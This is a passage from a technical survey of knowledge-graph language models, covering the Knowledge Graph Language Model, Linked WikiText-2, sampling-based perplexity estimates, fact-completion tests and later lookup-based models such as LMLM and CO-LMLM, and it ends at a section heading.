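When generating text, the model makes these choices once for each token. The probability of a particular token is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that lead to it. Suppose the text so far has described Super Mario Land as a platform game from 1989 and ends with "developed and published by". The table uses invented probabilities, leaves out minor routes, and assumes that the graph records Nintendo R&D1, a division of Nintendo, as the game's developer.

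| Route to the token "Nintendo" | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None: an ordinary word | 0.15 × 0.02 | 0.003 |
| New: Nintendo, from the whole graph | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| Related: Super Mario Land, publisher, Nintendo | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 0.4536 |
| Related: Super Mario Land, developer, Nintendo R&D1 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.1152 |
| Total | | 0.572 |

The first number in each calculation is the probability of the mention type, and the last is the probability of the token given everything chosen before it. For the related routes, the two numbers in between are the probabilities of the parent and the relation. In the publisher row, the model picks "related" with a probability of 0.8, Super Mario Land as the parent with 0.9, "publisher" as the relation with 0.7 and the token "Nintendo" with 0.9.

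Nintendo should not count as a new entity here under the definition of the mention types, because the local graph already contains it. But the formula for new entities covers the whole knowledge graph, including Nintendo, so choosing it as a new entity still has a small probability.

The "publisher" fact accounts for 79% of the total and the "developer" fact for 20%. If the model used the developer fact, it used the wrong one, but the token is the same, and the mistake shows only if the model goes on to write "R&D1". The choice also affects the local graph. The model can next use facts about Nintendo if it chose the publisher fact, or facts about the division if it chose the developer fact. If it wrote "Nintendo" as an ordinary word, the local graph doesn't change.

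### Names of more than one token

The model writes one token at a time, and a name like Super Mario Land has three tokens. EntityNLM handles longer names by counting down the remaining words of a mention. The Knowledge Graph Language Model has no such count among its variables, and neither *Barack's Wife Hillary* nor the instructions in the paper's code repository, *Knowledge Graph Language Model*, give a separate rule for continuing a name.

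Taken literally, the process starts again at every token. After writing "Super", the model has added the game to the local graph, so "Mario" should be labeled "related" through the reflexive relation. But the paper's example of annotated text gives the whole name a single label, "new". The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Incorporating and Eliciting Knowledge in Neural Language Models* (Logan, 2022), repeats both the process and the example without resolving the discrepancy.

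The alias encoder should help keep the words of a name together. Because it reads each alias in order, the vector for "Mario" can reflect that it follows "Super". But unlike Hayashi and colleagues' design, the published process doesn't force the model to finish a name.

### Linked WikiText-2

To learn these choices, the model needs text in which each mention is labeled with its entity, parent and relation. *Barack's Wife Hillary* introduced such a dataset, Linked WikiText-2. It contains nearly the same Wikipedia articles as WikiText-2, a common benchmark for language models, with links to Wikidata added automatically.

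The most reliable labels come from Wikipedia's links. If an editor has linked a phrase to another article, the phrase gets that article's Wikidata entry. But editors usually link only the first occurrence of a name, so an entity linker called neural-el looks for further mentions. Stanford CoreNLP finds pronouns and other phrases that refer to the same entity (coreferences).

The procedure then goes through the article token by token and builds a local graph. When it reaches an entity, it lists everything that Wikidata connects to that entity. If something on the list appears later in the article, the earlier entity becomes its parent. An entity can have several parents, and two entities can have more than one relation between them.

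String matching fills some of the remaining gaps. For each date in the graph, the procedure lists the ways of writing it, such as "December 7, 1941", "7-12-1941" and "1941". It does the same for units, such as "g" and "gram", but it doesn't round numbers or convert between units, so a length stored in kilometres won't match the same length in miles.

String matching is risky, as Hayashi and colleagues showed with the alias "New York". In *kglm-data*, the code that produced the annotations, a phrase has to match an alias in the local graph exactly, so "New York" can match the city only if something earlier in the article is connected to it. This should rule out many accidental matches, but not those where something earlier is connected to the wrong New York. The code also records whether each label came from an article link, the linker, coreference or string matching, so researchers can leave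 out the less reliable ones.

The training set has 600 articles with just over 2 million tokens, and the development and test sets have 60 articles each. The training articles contain 122,983 mentions of 41,058 different entities, and the labels use 1,291 relations. Each entity is mentioned only three times on average, which is very little for a model that has to learn facts from the text alone.

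Wikidata probably also covers these articles unusually well, because many of its facts come from Wikipedia. It would probably lack more of the facts in a newspaper story or a company report.

### Errors in the example sentence

The example in *Barack's Wife Hillary* is the full sentence about Super Mario Land, which describes the game as a launch title for "their Game Boy handheld game console". It has these labels:

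| Phrase | Type | Parent and relation |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Land | new | |
| 1989 | related | Super Mario Land, publication date |
| side-scrolling | new | |
| platform video game | related | Super Mario Land, genre |
| Nintendo | related | Super Mario Land, publisher |
| launch title | new | |
| Game Boy | related | Super Mario Land, platform; Nintendo, manufacturer (reversed) |
| handheld game console | related | Game Boy, instance of |

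"Side-scrolling" describes the game but is labeled "new" because Wikidata had no fact connecting the two. The paper acknowledges this mistake and says "platform video game" has the same one, but its own table correctly labels that phrase as the game's genre. "Launch title" also describes the game but is labeled "new". The word "their" refers to Nintendo but has no label, so the coreference program evidently missed it.

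The Game Boy has two parent entities, Super Mario Land and Nintendo. It is the platform for Super Mario Land, which is the relation expressed in the sentence, and it is also a product of Nintendo, which is true but less relevant. In Wikidata, the manufacturer relation runs from the Game Boy to Nintendo, so the label has to use the relation in reverse, which the paper's table appears to indicate with the prefix "R:". The local graph must therefore include some reversed facts.

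The labels show that a fact connects two entities in the text, but not that the sentence expresses the fact. If an article says that an actor died in Chicago and Wikidata lists Chicago only as his birthplace, the procedure can label the word "Chicago" with "place of birth". A model trained on many such labels could learn to use a birthplace in a sentence about a death.

### Training on the labels

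Because the labels supply the hidden choices, training is fairly simple. It minimises

loss = −Σ log p(x_t, E_t | x_<t, E_<t)

where x_t is the token at position t, E_t stands for the entity choices made there, and E_<t stands for the entities mentioned earlier. At "Nintendo", for example, training raises the probabilities of "related", of Super Mario Land as the parent, of "publisher" as the relation and of "Nintendo" as the token.

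If an entity has several possible parents, the calculation adds up their probabilities. For the Game Boy this gives

p(related) · [p(Super Mario Land) · p(platform) + p(Nintendo) · p(manufacturer)] · p(token)

where p(platform) and p(manufacturer) each depend on the parent, and p(token) on the entity. As an invented example, suppose the model gives Super Mario Land a probability of 0.5 as the parent and "platform" 0.2, and gives Nintendo 0.3 and "manufacturer" 0.1. The bracket is then 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, and the platform fact accounts for 77% of it. Training strengthens the two explanations in those proportions. In this way the model can come to prefer the more suitable explanation without a label that singles it out.

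Unlike Hayashi and colleagues' model, this one can't learn to ignore a false match. When every label for a phrase is wrong, it still learns to reproduce one of them.

The TransE vectors stay fixed during training, so the model can handle entities that never appeared in the training articles. The vectors cover only the entities in Linked WikiText-2 and those within two links of them in Wikidata, which makes searching for a new entity somewhat easier than searching all of Wikidata.

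### Scoring text without labels

Someone who wants to measure the model's perplexity on ordinary text doesn't have the labels. The probability of the text is then the sum over every possible set of labels E for the whole text:

p(x) = Σ p(x, E)

There are far too many sets to list. The forward-backward algorithm that Hayashi and colleagues used can't reduce the computation here either, because the facts available for the next token depend on the route taken so far. In the worked example, the local graph after "Nintendo" differed between routes, and so did those facts.

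*Barack's Wife Hillary* therefore estimates the sum by importance sampling, as Ji and colleagues had done for EntityNLM. A second model, the sampler, proposes sets of labels for the text. It resembles the main model but predicts the labels for a token after seeing the token, which is much easier. For K samples, the estimate is

p(x) ≈ (1/K) · Σ p(x, E_k) / q(E_k | x)

where q is the probability with which the sampler proposes a set of labels. Dividing by q corrects for the sampler's preferences, since a set that it proposes twice as often counts half as much each time.

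In a made-up example, a text has only two possible sets of labels, A and B. The main model assigns a probability of 0.06 to the text with A and 0.02 to the text with B, so the text's total probability is 0.08. If the sampler proposes each set half the time, a sample of A gives 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 and a sample of B gives 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the average over many samples approaches 0.08. If the sampler proposes A 75% of the time and B 25%, every sample gives exactly 0.08, so one is enough.

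Now suppose the sampler proposes A 99% of the time. A sample of A gives about 0.061 and a sample of B gives 2. The long-run average is still 0.08, but ten samples will contain no B about 90% of the time. The estimate will then be too low, which makes the perplexity too high.

Logan and colleagues prove that this bias tends to make the perplexity estimated by sampling worse than the model's true perplexity. The sampler can use later tokens in the test text without giving the model an unfair advantage, because dividing by q corrects the estimate.

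The size of the bias depends heavily on how the samples are drawn and averaged. The original evaluation averaged over samples for the whole test set at once. Logan and colleagues also tried averaging separately for each shorter stretch of text and then combining the results, so that good labels for one passage still count when the same sample has poor labels elsewhere. For the same trained model, this lowered the estimated perplexity from 48.2 to 36.6. When they also made the sampler propose unlikely labels slightly more often, the estimate fell to 29.6, but proposing them much more often raised it to 3,756. When the sampler had no access to the tokens it was labelling or to later ones, the estimate was 71.9.

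More samples also improved the perplexity estimates, which were still falling at 1,000 samples. Logan and colleagues continued to 10,000 for EntityNLM without reaching a stable value. They also tried adding up only the sets of labels to which the sampler gave the highest probability, which gives a firm upper limit on the perplexity. For the Knowledge Graph Language Model, this limit was 153.7 with the single most likely set and 152.6 with the ten most likely. The probability of a text is evidently spread over a very large number of possible sets of labels, so a few likely sets account for little of it.

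An ordinary language model has no hidden labels, so its perplexity can be computed exactly. The Knowledge Graph Language Model's perplexity is estimated by sampling, which tends to put it at a disadvantage when the two are compared. A comparison with EntityNLM is less certain, because both perplexities are estimates and either could be further from its true value.

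## What the tests of the Knowledge Graph Language Model showed

*Barack's Wife Hillary* reports two tests of the Knowledge Graph Language Model. The first measured perplexity on Linked WikiText-2, and the model had by far the best score of the four compared. In the second, the model completed sentences such as "Bob Dylan was born in". It did very well on birthplaces but got none of the capital cities right.

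### Perplexity with and without relations

The developers compared the model with three others. AWD-LSTM was a strong standard language model at the time. EntityNLM tracks entities but doesn't use a knowledge graph. EntityCopyNet is a reduced version of the Knowledge Graph Language Model that treats every mention of an entity as new. It picks each entity from the whole graph and can copy its aliases, but it can't follow relations.

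| Model | Perplexity | Unknown-penalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 74.8 | 165.8 |
| EntityNLM | 85.4 | 189.2 |
| EntityCopyNet | 76.1 | 144.0 |
| Knowledge Graph Language Model | 44.1 | 88.5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison because models get no credit there for predicting placeholders. In that column, the full model scores 47% lower than AWD-LSTM, a difference of 77 points. Copying names without relations accounts for about 22 of those points, and adding relations accounts for the other 55. Copying names alone did not improve ordinary perplexity.

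In Ahn and colleagues' tests, by contrast, almost all the improvement came from copying. Their model chose among a few dozen facts about a given topic, so the right name was fairly easy to find. EntityCopyNet has to find the right name among all the entities in the graph, and relations narrow the search.

However, some of the 55 points probably come from how the full model repeats entities rather than from its use of facts. It uses its "reflexive" relation to mention an entity again, while EntityCopyNet has to search the whole graph every time. The developers didn't test a version that could repeat entities but not use facts, so the results don't separate the two effects.

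### Which way the estimates err

Sampling tends to make the estimated perplexity too high, because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the text's probability. The estimated probability is right on average, but the average of several logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. In the earlier example with two sets of labels, half the samples gave 0.12 and half gave 0.04. The average of their logarithms is the logarithm of 0.069, which is lower than the correct probability of 0.08. For a text of one token, this means a perplexity of 14.4 instead of 12.5. This bias puts the Knowledge Graph Language Model at a disadvantage in the comparison with AWD-LSTM, whose perplexity is exact.

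The perplexity estimate can still be too low by chance, but this is very unlikely on a text this long. Since the estimated probability of the text is never negative and is right on average, the chance that it is c or more times too high is at most 1/c. For the perplexity to be just 1% too low on the test set's 236,062 tokens, the estimated probability would have to be too high by a factor of 1.01^236,062, or about 10^1,020. Unless the code has a mistake, the model's true perplexity on this text is not meaningfully above 44.1.

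EntityCopyNet's score is a sampling estimate too, so the split between 22 and 55 points is only approximate.

Logan and two colleagues evaluated the trained model again and got 48.2 with settings close to the original ones, and well below 44.1 with better sampling. One of their estimates, 86.8, was worse than AWD-LSTM's score, but the sampler used for it could not see the tokens it was labelling. All three researchers had worked on the original paper, so this was not an independent replication. Anyone repeating the test now needs a newer copy of the dataset, because the developers have since added end markers to it, according to the notes to their code, *kglm model*.

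### An uneven comparison

The Knowledge Graph Language Model also had much more information than AWD-LSTM. Both learned from the same 600 articles, but only the Knowledge Graph Language Model had labels for them and access to Wikidata. Wikidata probably covers these articles unusually well, and some of its dates may have been copied from the test articles themselves. The model is designed to look up such dates, but its advantage would probably be smaller on other kinds of text. A fairer baseline would have been an ordinary language model that received the same facts as text.

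A perplexity of 44.1 was also not especially low for 2019. Logan cites 65.8 for AWD-LSTM on the original WikiText-2 and 18.3 for GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on far more text. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones above, since the articles differ slightly and the models divide text into tokens differently. Logan raises the more basic objection that it is unclear what a difference between 65.8 and 18.3 implies about how often each model gets a fact right.

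### Completing factual sentences

The second test measured this more directly. The developers chose six relations, wrote one sentence opening for each and filled it in with 100 different subjects. They tested the Knowledge Graph Language Model twice, once with the subject's correct graph entry supplied and once with an automatic entity linker. One of the developers, Nelson Liu, judged by hand whether the predicted next tokens were correct. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of cases in which the most probable token was correct, and the second is the percentage in which any of the five most probable tokens was.

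| Opening | Graph model, entry supplied | Graph model, automatic linking | GPT-2 | AWD-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X was born in | 94 / 95 | 85 / 92 | 14 / 14 | 0 / 9 |
| X was born on | 65 / 68 | 61 / 67 | 8 / 9 | 0 / 25 |
| X was written by | 61 / 62 | 25 / 28 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| X is a city in the state of | 9 / 59 | 4 / 59 | 62 / 62 | 0 / 13 |
| X is married to | 2 / 2 | 1 / 19 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
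| The capital of X is | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 6 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
| Average | 38.5 / 47.7 | 29.3 / 44.8 | 15.3 / 15.8 | 0.0 / 8.2 |

The graph model had a higher average than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 had learned from over 8 million documents. But nearly all of that average comes from birthplaces, birth dates and authors. On the other three relations combined, the graph model got 11 of 300 right even with the entry supplied, while GPT-2 got 70. The size of the GPT-2 model is also unclear, because *Barack's Wife Hillary* calls it the small version but Logan's thesis gives identical scores for the medium one.

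The paper describes the results with automatic linking as comparable to those with the correct entry. That is fair for birthplaces and birth dates, but automatic linking lowered the score for book authors from 61% to 25%. Book titles are probably harder to link than people's names because a title like "Ulysses" can also refer to other things.

### Birthplaces and capitals

According to the paper, the model scored 0% on capitals because it failed to pick the correct relation from the prompt. Missing facts don't explain the score, because the test facts came from Wikidata, and neither does linking, because the model was given the entry.

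The output for India suggests that the model can also fail one step earlier. After "The capital of India is", its most probable token was "a", so it was apparently generating an ordinary word instead of a fact. The training articles are probably the reason. In an encyclopedia, a place or a year almost always follows "was born in", but "a" or "the" very often follows "is". The model also had only 600 articles from which to learn when to use a particular relation.

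When the answer was a state, it was among the model's five most probable tokens 59% of the time but came first only 9% of the time. If the model had always ranked the right answer first among those five, it would have nearly matched GPT-2's 62%.

### What counted as correct

For "Paris Hilton was born in", the reference answer was New York City. GPT-2 gave "New" and the graph model gave "1981". Both counted as correct, because Hilton was born in New York City in 1981. The 94% for birthplaces may therefore include some birth years, which continue the sentence truthfully but come from the wrong relation.

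The records of this test are inconsistent, though. Logan's thesis describes a rule under which a token counts as correct only if it appears in an alias of the reference answer, which would make "1981" wrong. The conference poster for *Barack's Wife Hillary* also gives the graph model's answer as "New".

Judging a single token is lenient in some ways, because a model that got credit for "New" might have gone on to write "New Orleans". For Arnold Schwarzenegger's birthday, 30 July 1947, GPT-2 got credit for "July" and the graph model for "30", but neither token shows that the model would have got the whole date right.

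The test can also count a reasonable continuation as wrong. After "Ulysses is a book that was written by", GPT-2 gave "a", which was marked wrong even though the sentence could have continued "a novelist from Dublin". GPT-2's 0% on authors may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt more than what the model knew. Logan makes a similar point about low scores in general, and reports that an automatic search for better prompts reached 43.3% on a related test of another model, BERT, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier prompts.

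At least one reference answer was wrong. The reference answer for "Madonna is married to" was Carlos Leon, who is the father of her daughter but was never her husband.

None of the tests measured accuracy in long passages that the model writes freely. The prompts in the second test all call for a fact, whereas in an article the model also has to determine when a fact is appropriate. The developers didn't count false statements in generated articles or check whether dates and names were complete. Mistakes seem most likely in long articles because the local graph keeps growing.

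### Successors from 2020 to 2022

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-2's 14% on birthplaces is a poor guide to current models, which can recall most facts about well-known people without a graph. Researchers also soon replaced LSTMs with transformers, the type of network that current language models use. Several of the transformer designs still used external facts but no longer copied their wording.

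One of these was the model that Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, built to fill a gap in a text with an entity. For the question "Where was Charles Darwin born?", it adds a gap at the end and computes a vector for it. It compares this vector with one for every stored pair of subject and relation, and retrieves the objects of the best match, (Charles Darwin, born in). It then combines their vector f with a vector c, which represents the answer suggested by the text alone:

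q = λ · c + (1 − λ) · f

Here λ is the probability that no stored fact applies. The model answers with the entity whose vector best matches q.

On trivia questions, this model got 63.3% right, compared with 53.4% for a version without the stored facts. On the questions that its facts could answer, the scores were 73.9% and 59.1%. However, three-quarters of the test answers were also answers to training questions. When Verga and colleagues removed this overlap and hid the relevant facts from both the training text and the store, accuracy dropped to 38.7%. Adding the facts to the store at test time, without further training, raised accuracy to 48.0%.

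Overriding what the model had learned was harder. When Verga and colleagues replaced the stored answers with plausible false ones, the model gave the new answer for only 30% of the questions. The old answers were still in its weights and could influence the result through c.

That model answers questions but doesn't write passages. In *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models*, Liu, Yogatama and Blunsom (2022) tested a model that does write them. It takes the five most distinctive entities from the preceding stretch of text, retrieves up to 300 triples about them and turns each triple into a vector. For each token, it combines a weighted average of these vectors with its representation of the text, then chooses a word from the general vocabulary.

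Liu and colleagues trained the model on WikiText-103, which has about 50 times as much text as Linked WikiText-2. With facts from Freebase, its perplexity on the development set was 19.0, the same as without any facts. Liu and colleagues think that Freebase facts, such as occupations, birthplaces and religions, are too general to help in most contexts. Triples that a program had extracted from the training articles lowered the perplexity slightly, to 18.5. Most of that gain remained when they used only the subjects and objects of the triples, which gave a perplexity of 18.7.

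This gives reason to doubt that the large improvement of 2019 would carry over to bigger models, but it doesn't show that copying would have failed. A model that averages hundreds of facts into one vector can easily lose the exact value. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the Knowledge Graph Language Model for comparison, because they considered its setup too different.

Retrieving text worked about as well as retrieving triples. On the test set, a model that looked up similar passages scored 19.0, one that used triples scored 19.2, and one that used both scored 18.6. Five annotators compared continuations of 1,000 passages and, by majority vote, found the version with triples more knowledgeable than the one without in 584 cases. They judged which text was better and did not check each statement.

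In *WikiGraphs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) gave a model whole graphs, pairing Wikipedia articles with parts of Freebase. They found that the graphs improved the generated text but still saw "large room for improvement". Liu and colleagues object that the graph for each article was built using the article itself, which makes the text easier to predict.

Some models improved without using triples. Logan's thesis describes KnowBERT, a version of BERT with added entity vectors. One test of factual recall gives 1 point for ranking the right answer first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on. BERT averaged 0.09 on this test, and a version of KnowBERT with vectors made from Wikipedia descriptions averaged 0.26. In early experiments, vectors made from Wikidata relations did not improve the results.

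*Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) kept the facts entirely in the model's weights. The model received information about which entities appeared in the training text, and it scored 40% to 80% higher than GPT-2 models on a fact-completion test. A model can evidently get some of the benefit of linking text to entities without copying facts, but it then has no stored triple that a person could correct.

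## Pretraining a model to look facts up

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) at Cornell University returned to copying values from stored triples, this time with transformers. Their models stop partway through a sentence to write a query such as (Napoleon, Birth Date), receive the value from a database, and then continue the sentence. The group later changed "large" to "limited", so this kind of model is now usually called a limited memory language model, or LMLM. Training includes lookups from the first step and does not reward the model for memorising the values.

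### How many facts fit in the weights

The case for looking facts up starts from a limit on memorising them. Suppose a model has N weights and each can hold b bits of information, so that together they can take 2^(bN) different states. A list of F facts, each with V equally likely values, can take V^F different forms. A model that has memorised the list needs a different state for each form, so

F · log₂(V) ≤ b · N

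and the number of facts can grow only in proportion to the number of weights. Experiments with small transformers agree. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports that the number of facts they could learn with at least 99% accuracy rose in proportion to their size.

For real language models, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the limit at about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight under ideal training, and cites estimates of up to 3.6. Zhao and colleagues' database has 54.6 million triples, and their largest model has 382 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, that model could hold 764 million bits, or 14 bits per triple. Fourteen bits can distinguish about 16,000 values, which is too few for a date of birth within a single century (about 36,500 possibilities). Many other values, such as nationalities, need fewer bits, but the model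 also needs weights for grammar and everything else, so a good part of the database probably wouldn't fit.

Actual recall also depends on how often a topic appears in the training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that recall of scholarly references follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of model size and topic frequency. At the bottom of the curve, models invent references that follow a template. Increasing model size mostly improves recall on rarer topics, because recall on common ones has already levelled off. The curve accounted for about 60% of the variation among 16 models, and the pattern held across a wider group of 38.

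Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of weights limits how many facts a model can memorise, but that a model with access to an external store can recall an unlimited number of facts using a simple circuit. The circuit can stay simple because copying a name into a query and copying the answer out takes the same steps however many facts the store holds. The 2025 version of the paper is titled *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, and the 2026 version is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

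The limit on memorising applies to facts that a model can't infer from other facts, since predictable values take fewer bits. Unlimited recall requires that the store contains the fact, the text identifies the subject, and the query returns the right value. The model also needs weights to learn how ordinary sentences express each relation. The argument is a good reason to build a model that looks facts up, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained model will do so correctly.

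### Writing lookups into the training text

Zhao and colleagues trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which contains no lookups, so they had to add them. They first had GPT-4o, a large commercial model, insert lookups into about 2,000 passages. In a sentence about Beyoncé, for example, it inserted lookups for her birth date, nationality and occupation. The value for her occupation is the whole phrase "singer, songwriter, record producer, actress". Storing a list as one value avoids the random choice that the Knowledge Graph Language Model makes among Elvis Presley's awards.

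GPT-4o reads the whole passage before adding lookups, so it sometimes inserts a query that depends on later text. To find these cases, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on annotated passages. They discarded the lookups whose entity or relation was hardest for this model to predict, using the worst 10% as the cut-off. They trained another copy of Llama on the cleaned passages and used it to annotate the rest of the corpus.

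The database comes from the same annotations. Its 54.6 million triples contain 9.5 million distinct entities, 16.2 million values and 8.5 million relations, while Linked WikiText-2 uses 1,291 relations from Wikidata. In the new database, a relation is whatever phrase the annotating model wrote, so "Birth Date" and "Date of Birth" could be two separate relations. On average, each relation appears in about six triples. The database is structured like a knowledge graph but lacks the consistent vocabulary that makes Wikidata easy to query.

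### The Napoleon sentence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the format with a sentence about Napoleon's birth. They added special markers to the model's vocabulary to separate the lookup from the ordinary text.

| Part of the sequence | Source when generating | Counts in the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born on | Model | Yes |
| Marker that opens a lookup | Model | Yes |
| Napoleon | Model | Yes |
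| Separator | Model | Yes |
| Birth_Date | Model | Yes |
| Marker that requests the value | Model | Yes |
| August 15, 1769 | Database | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | Added automatically | No |
| August 15, 1769 | Model | Yes |

With the lookup removed, the sentence is "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769". The date appears twice in the full sequence, and training treats the two occurrences differently. The loss is

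loss = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

where the sum leaves out the returned values and the closing markers. Leaving tokens out of the loss is known as masking.

An ordinary model is trained to predict "1769" after "Napoleon was born on August 15", which it can do reliably only by storing the year in its weights. An LMLM's training loss excludes the first occurrence of the date, and the model can predict the second by copying the first.

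Zhao and colleagues tested masking on questions and answers about invented authors. The model quickly became good at predicting the values when trained with an ordinary loss but stayed bad at it when trained with masking, which suggests that few of these facts entered the weights. However, masking only works for facts that the annotating model marked. Any fact it missed remains ordinary text, which the model being trained can memorise.

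Unlike the summariser of See and colleagues, an LMLM has no separate copying mechanism. After a lookup, it predicts the fact from its general vocabulary like any other text, so what it writes can differ from the returned value. In a biography of the footballer Ko Itakura, the 382-million-weight model queried the database for the year he joined a club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". So a fact that follows a lookup may not have come from the database, and checking requires comparing it with the returned value.

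### Matching a query by similarity

With 8.5 million relation names, a query will often differ slightly from the wording in the database. A small separate network therefore turns the query into a vector and compares it with a vector for each stored triple, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The database returns the value of the most similar triple if the similarity is at least 0.6, and the word "unknown" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues didn't train the model to handle that reply, so the model continues writing from there.

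This method tolerates differences in wording, but it can return a fact about the wrong relation, as in Itakura's case. When Zhao and colleagues restricted the model to queries that exist in the database, its FActScore fell from 31.9% to 23.5%. They suggest that their database was too small for such strict matching.

### A marker instead of a mention type

An LMLM replaces the Knowledge Graph Language Model's separate choices of mention type, parent and relation with ordinary next-token prediction. After "Napoleon was born on", the marker that opens a lookup is one of the possible next tokens, along with every word in the vocabulary. If the model picks the marker, it then writes the entity and the relation in words.

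This makes the model more flexible. It has no local graph, so it can query any entity at any time, even one the text hasn't mentioned. It also doesn't need an entity linker, because it writes the name itself. But a name is less precise than a Wikidata entry. The query (Colorado River, length) fits all eight Colorado Rivers and doesn't specify which one the text is about.

In the experiments, the models had some help deciding when to look something up. For the biographies, Zhao and colleagues added 5 to the score of the opening marker, which multiplies its odds relative to any ordinary word by e^5, or about 148. For the sentence-completion test, they forced a lookup at the gap. The results therefore indicate how well the models write queries and use the answers, but not how well they decide when to look something up without help.

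### Three kinds of perplexity

Lookups make perplexity harder to define, as hidden labels did for the Knowledge Graph Language Model, because the same sentence could come with a lookup, without one or with a differently worded one. Zhao and colleagues don't try to add up these possibilities. They report three simpler measures, all using test passages with lookups already marked:

| Measure | Position of the lookup | Query | Value | Tokens scored |
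|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Given | Given | Correct value given | Original text |
| Dynamic | Given | Written by the model | Whatever the database returns | Original text |
| Normalised | Predicted by the model | Predicted by the model | Correct value given | Original text and queries |

All three measures divide by the number of tokens in the original text. The static measure is a best case because the value is taken from the test passage itself and appears in the model's input just before the model has to write it. The dynamic measure includes failed queries but not the decision about where a lookup belongs. The normalised measure includes that decision but is calculated as if every lookup succeeds.

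The comparison models had the same architecture and training text, but no lookups. The LMLMs had lower perplexity on all three measures and at all four sizes, and their dynamic perplexity was 1.98 points lower on average. None of the measures combines the position, query and retrieval of a lookup, so the results probably overstate the LMLMs' advantage somewhat.

### Scores against models of the same size

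Zhao and colleagues generated 100 biographies with each model and scored them with FActScore. They also tested the models on T-REx, a set of 11,615 statements that are each missing the last word. For example, "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ..." should end with "actor". An answer counts as correct if the right word is among the first five words the model writes.

| Model size | FActScore, control | FActScore, LMLM | T-REx, control | T-REx, LMLM |
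|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 10.7 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 54.6 |
| 176 million | 10.1 | 30.6 | 46.3 | 54.1 |
| 355 million | 14.4 | 23.9 | 44.9 | 58.7 |
| 382 million | 14.0 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 58.1 |

These are large improvements, and the lookups probably caused them, since each control learned from the same text. But even the best LMLM wrote about 34 claims per biography, and only about 11 of them had support. The database also came from Wikipedia, which FActScore normally uses as its reference, so it should have covered the relevant facts unusually well.

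The T-REx improvement is less convincing at the largest size. When only the first token counted, the 382-million-weight model scored 34.6% and its control scored 34.5%. On five general tests of language understanding, they scored 37.8% and 37.7%. Random guessing gives 30.7%, so any harm from the lookups would be hard to detect with these tests.

Zhao and colleagues also compare their largest model with Llama 2 7B, which has 18 times as many weights and a FActScore of 34.0%. This comparison is less informative because Llama 2 hadn't specialised in encyclopedia articles, so its score partly reflects the kind of text it generated. Given the start of Itakura's biography, for example, it wrote a story about a swordsman.

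### A mislabelled baseline

The usual alternative to a database of triples is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the best passages in front of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four passages from Wikipedia. The model with passages had a lower FActScore than the LMLM of the same size (20.1% versus 23.9%) but a higher score on T-REx (75.8% versus 58.7%).

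The paper's table gives the retrieval baseline and the matched control the same label, but they are different models. Without passages, the baseline scored 15.2% and 28.4%, the same as OpenAI's released 355-million-weight GPT-2, while the matched control scored 14.4% and 44.9%. The appendix also states that the retrieval test used OpenAI's model. So the LMLM's 3.8-point lead on biographies is over a model trained on different text, and the results don't show how the matched control would have done with the same passages.

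### Replacing the written query with a vector

*CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) kept masked lookups but dropped the triples. "Co" stands for continuous query. The model still writes a marker to look up a fact, but it doesn't write out an entity or a relation. Instead, the query is the model's hidden state at the marker, which is the list of numbers that the last layer computes there. The store compares this vector with its keys and returns the text stored with the closest one.

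The stored values are pieces of text copied from the training documents, such as "January 27, 1997" or "American silent comedy film", and each is linked to its source document. Because the values don't have to fit a subject and a relation, the model can also look up facts that are awkward to express as triples.

Training needs an extra step to make the vectors useful for searching. For every marked fact, a small model writes a question that the fact answers. The fact after "Napoleon was born on" might come with "When was Napoleon born?" The language model reads both the document and the question. Let f be its vector at the marker in the document and q its vector at the end of the question, both scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss for f is

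−log( exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · q′ / τ) )

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch, including the right one, and τ is 0.07. The loss is low when f is much closer to its own question than to the others.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two questions, and f has a similarity of 0.80 with the right one and 0.75 with the wrong one. The right question then gets a share of 67% and the loss is 0.40. If training lowers the similarity with the wrong question to 0.50, the share rises to 98.6% and the loss falls to 0.014. The procedure also applies the same loss from questions to facts. It adds the average of the two losses, multiplied by 0.25, to the ordinary next-token loss. As in the first LMLM, the next-token loss leaves out the facts.

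The model uses the questions only during training. Afterwards it processes the corpus once more, and its vector at each marked fact becomes the key for that text. Two differently worded sentences about Napoleon's birth should have similar vectors, because training has moved both towards the vectors of similar questions.

The annotation is more thorough than in 2025 but still imperfect. Claude Opus 5, another AI model, checked the annotations of 25 Wikipedia articles and found that the annotating models had missed 19 of 723 facts. The fact, the question and the paraphrased answer were all correct in 76% of the annotations. The researchers also looked through several of the documents themselves.

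### Perplexity and factual precision

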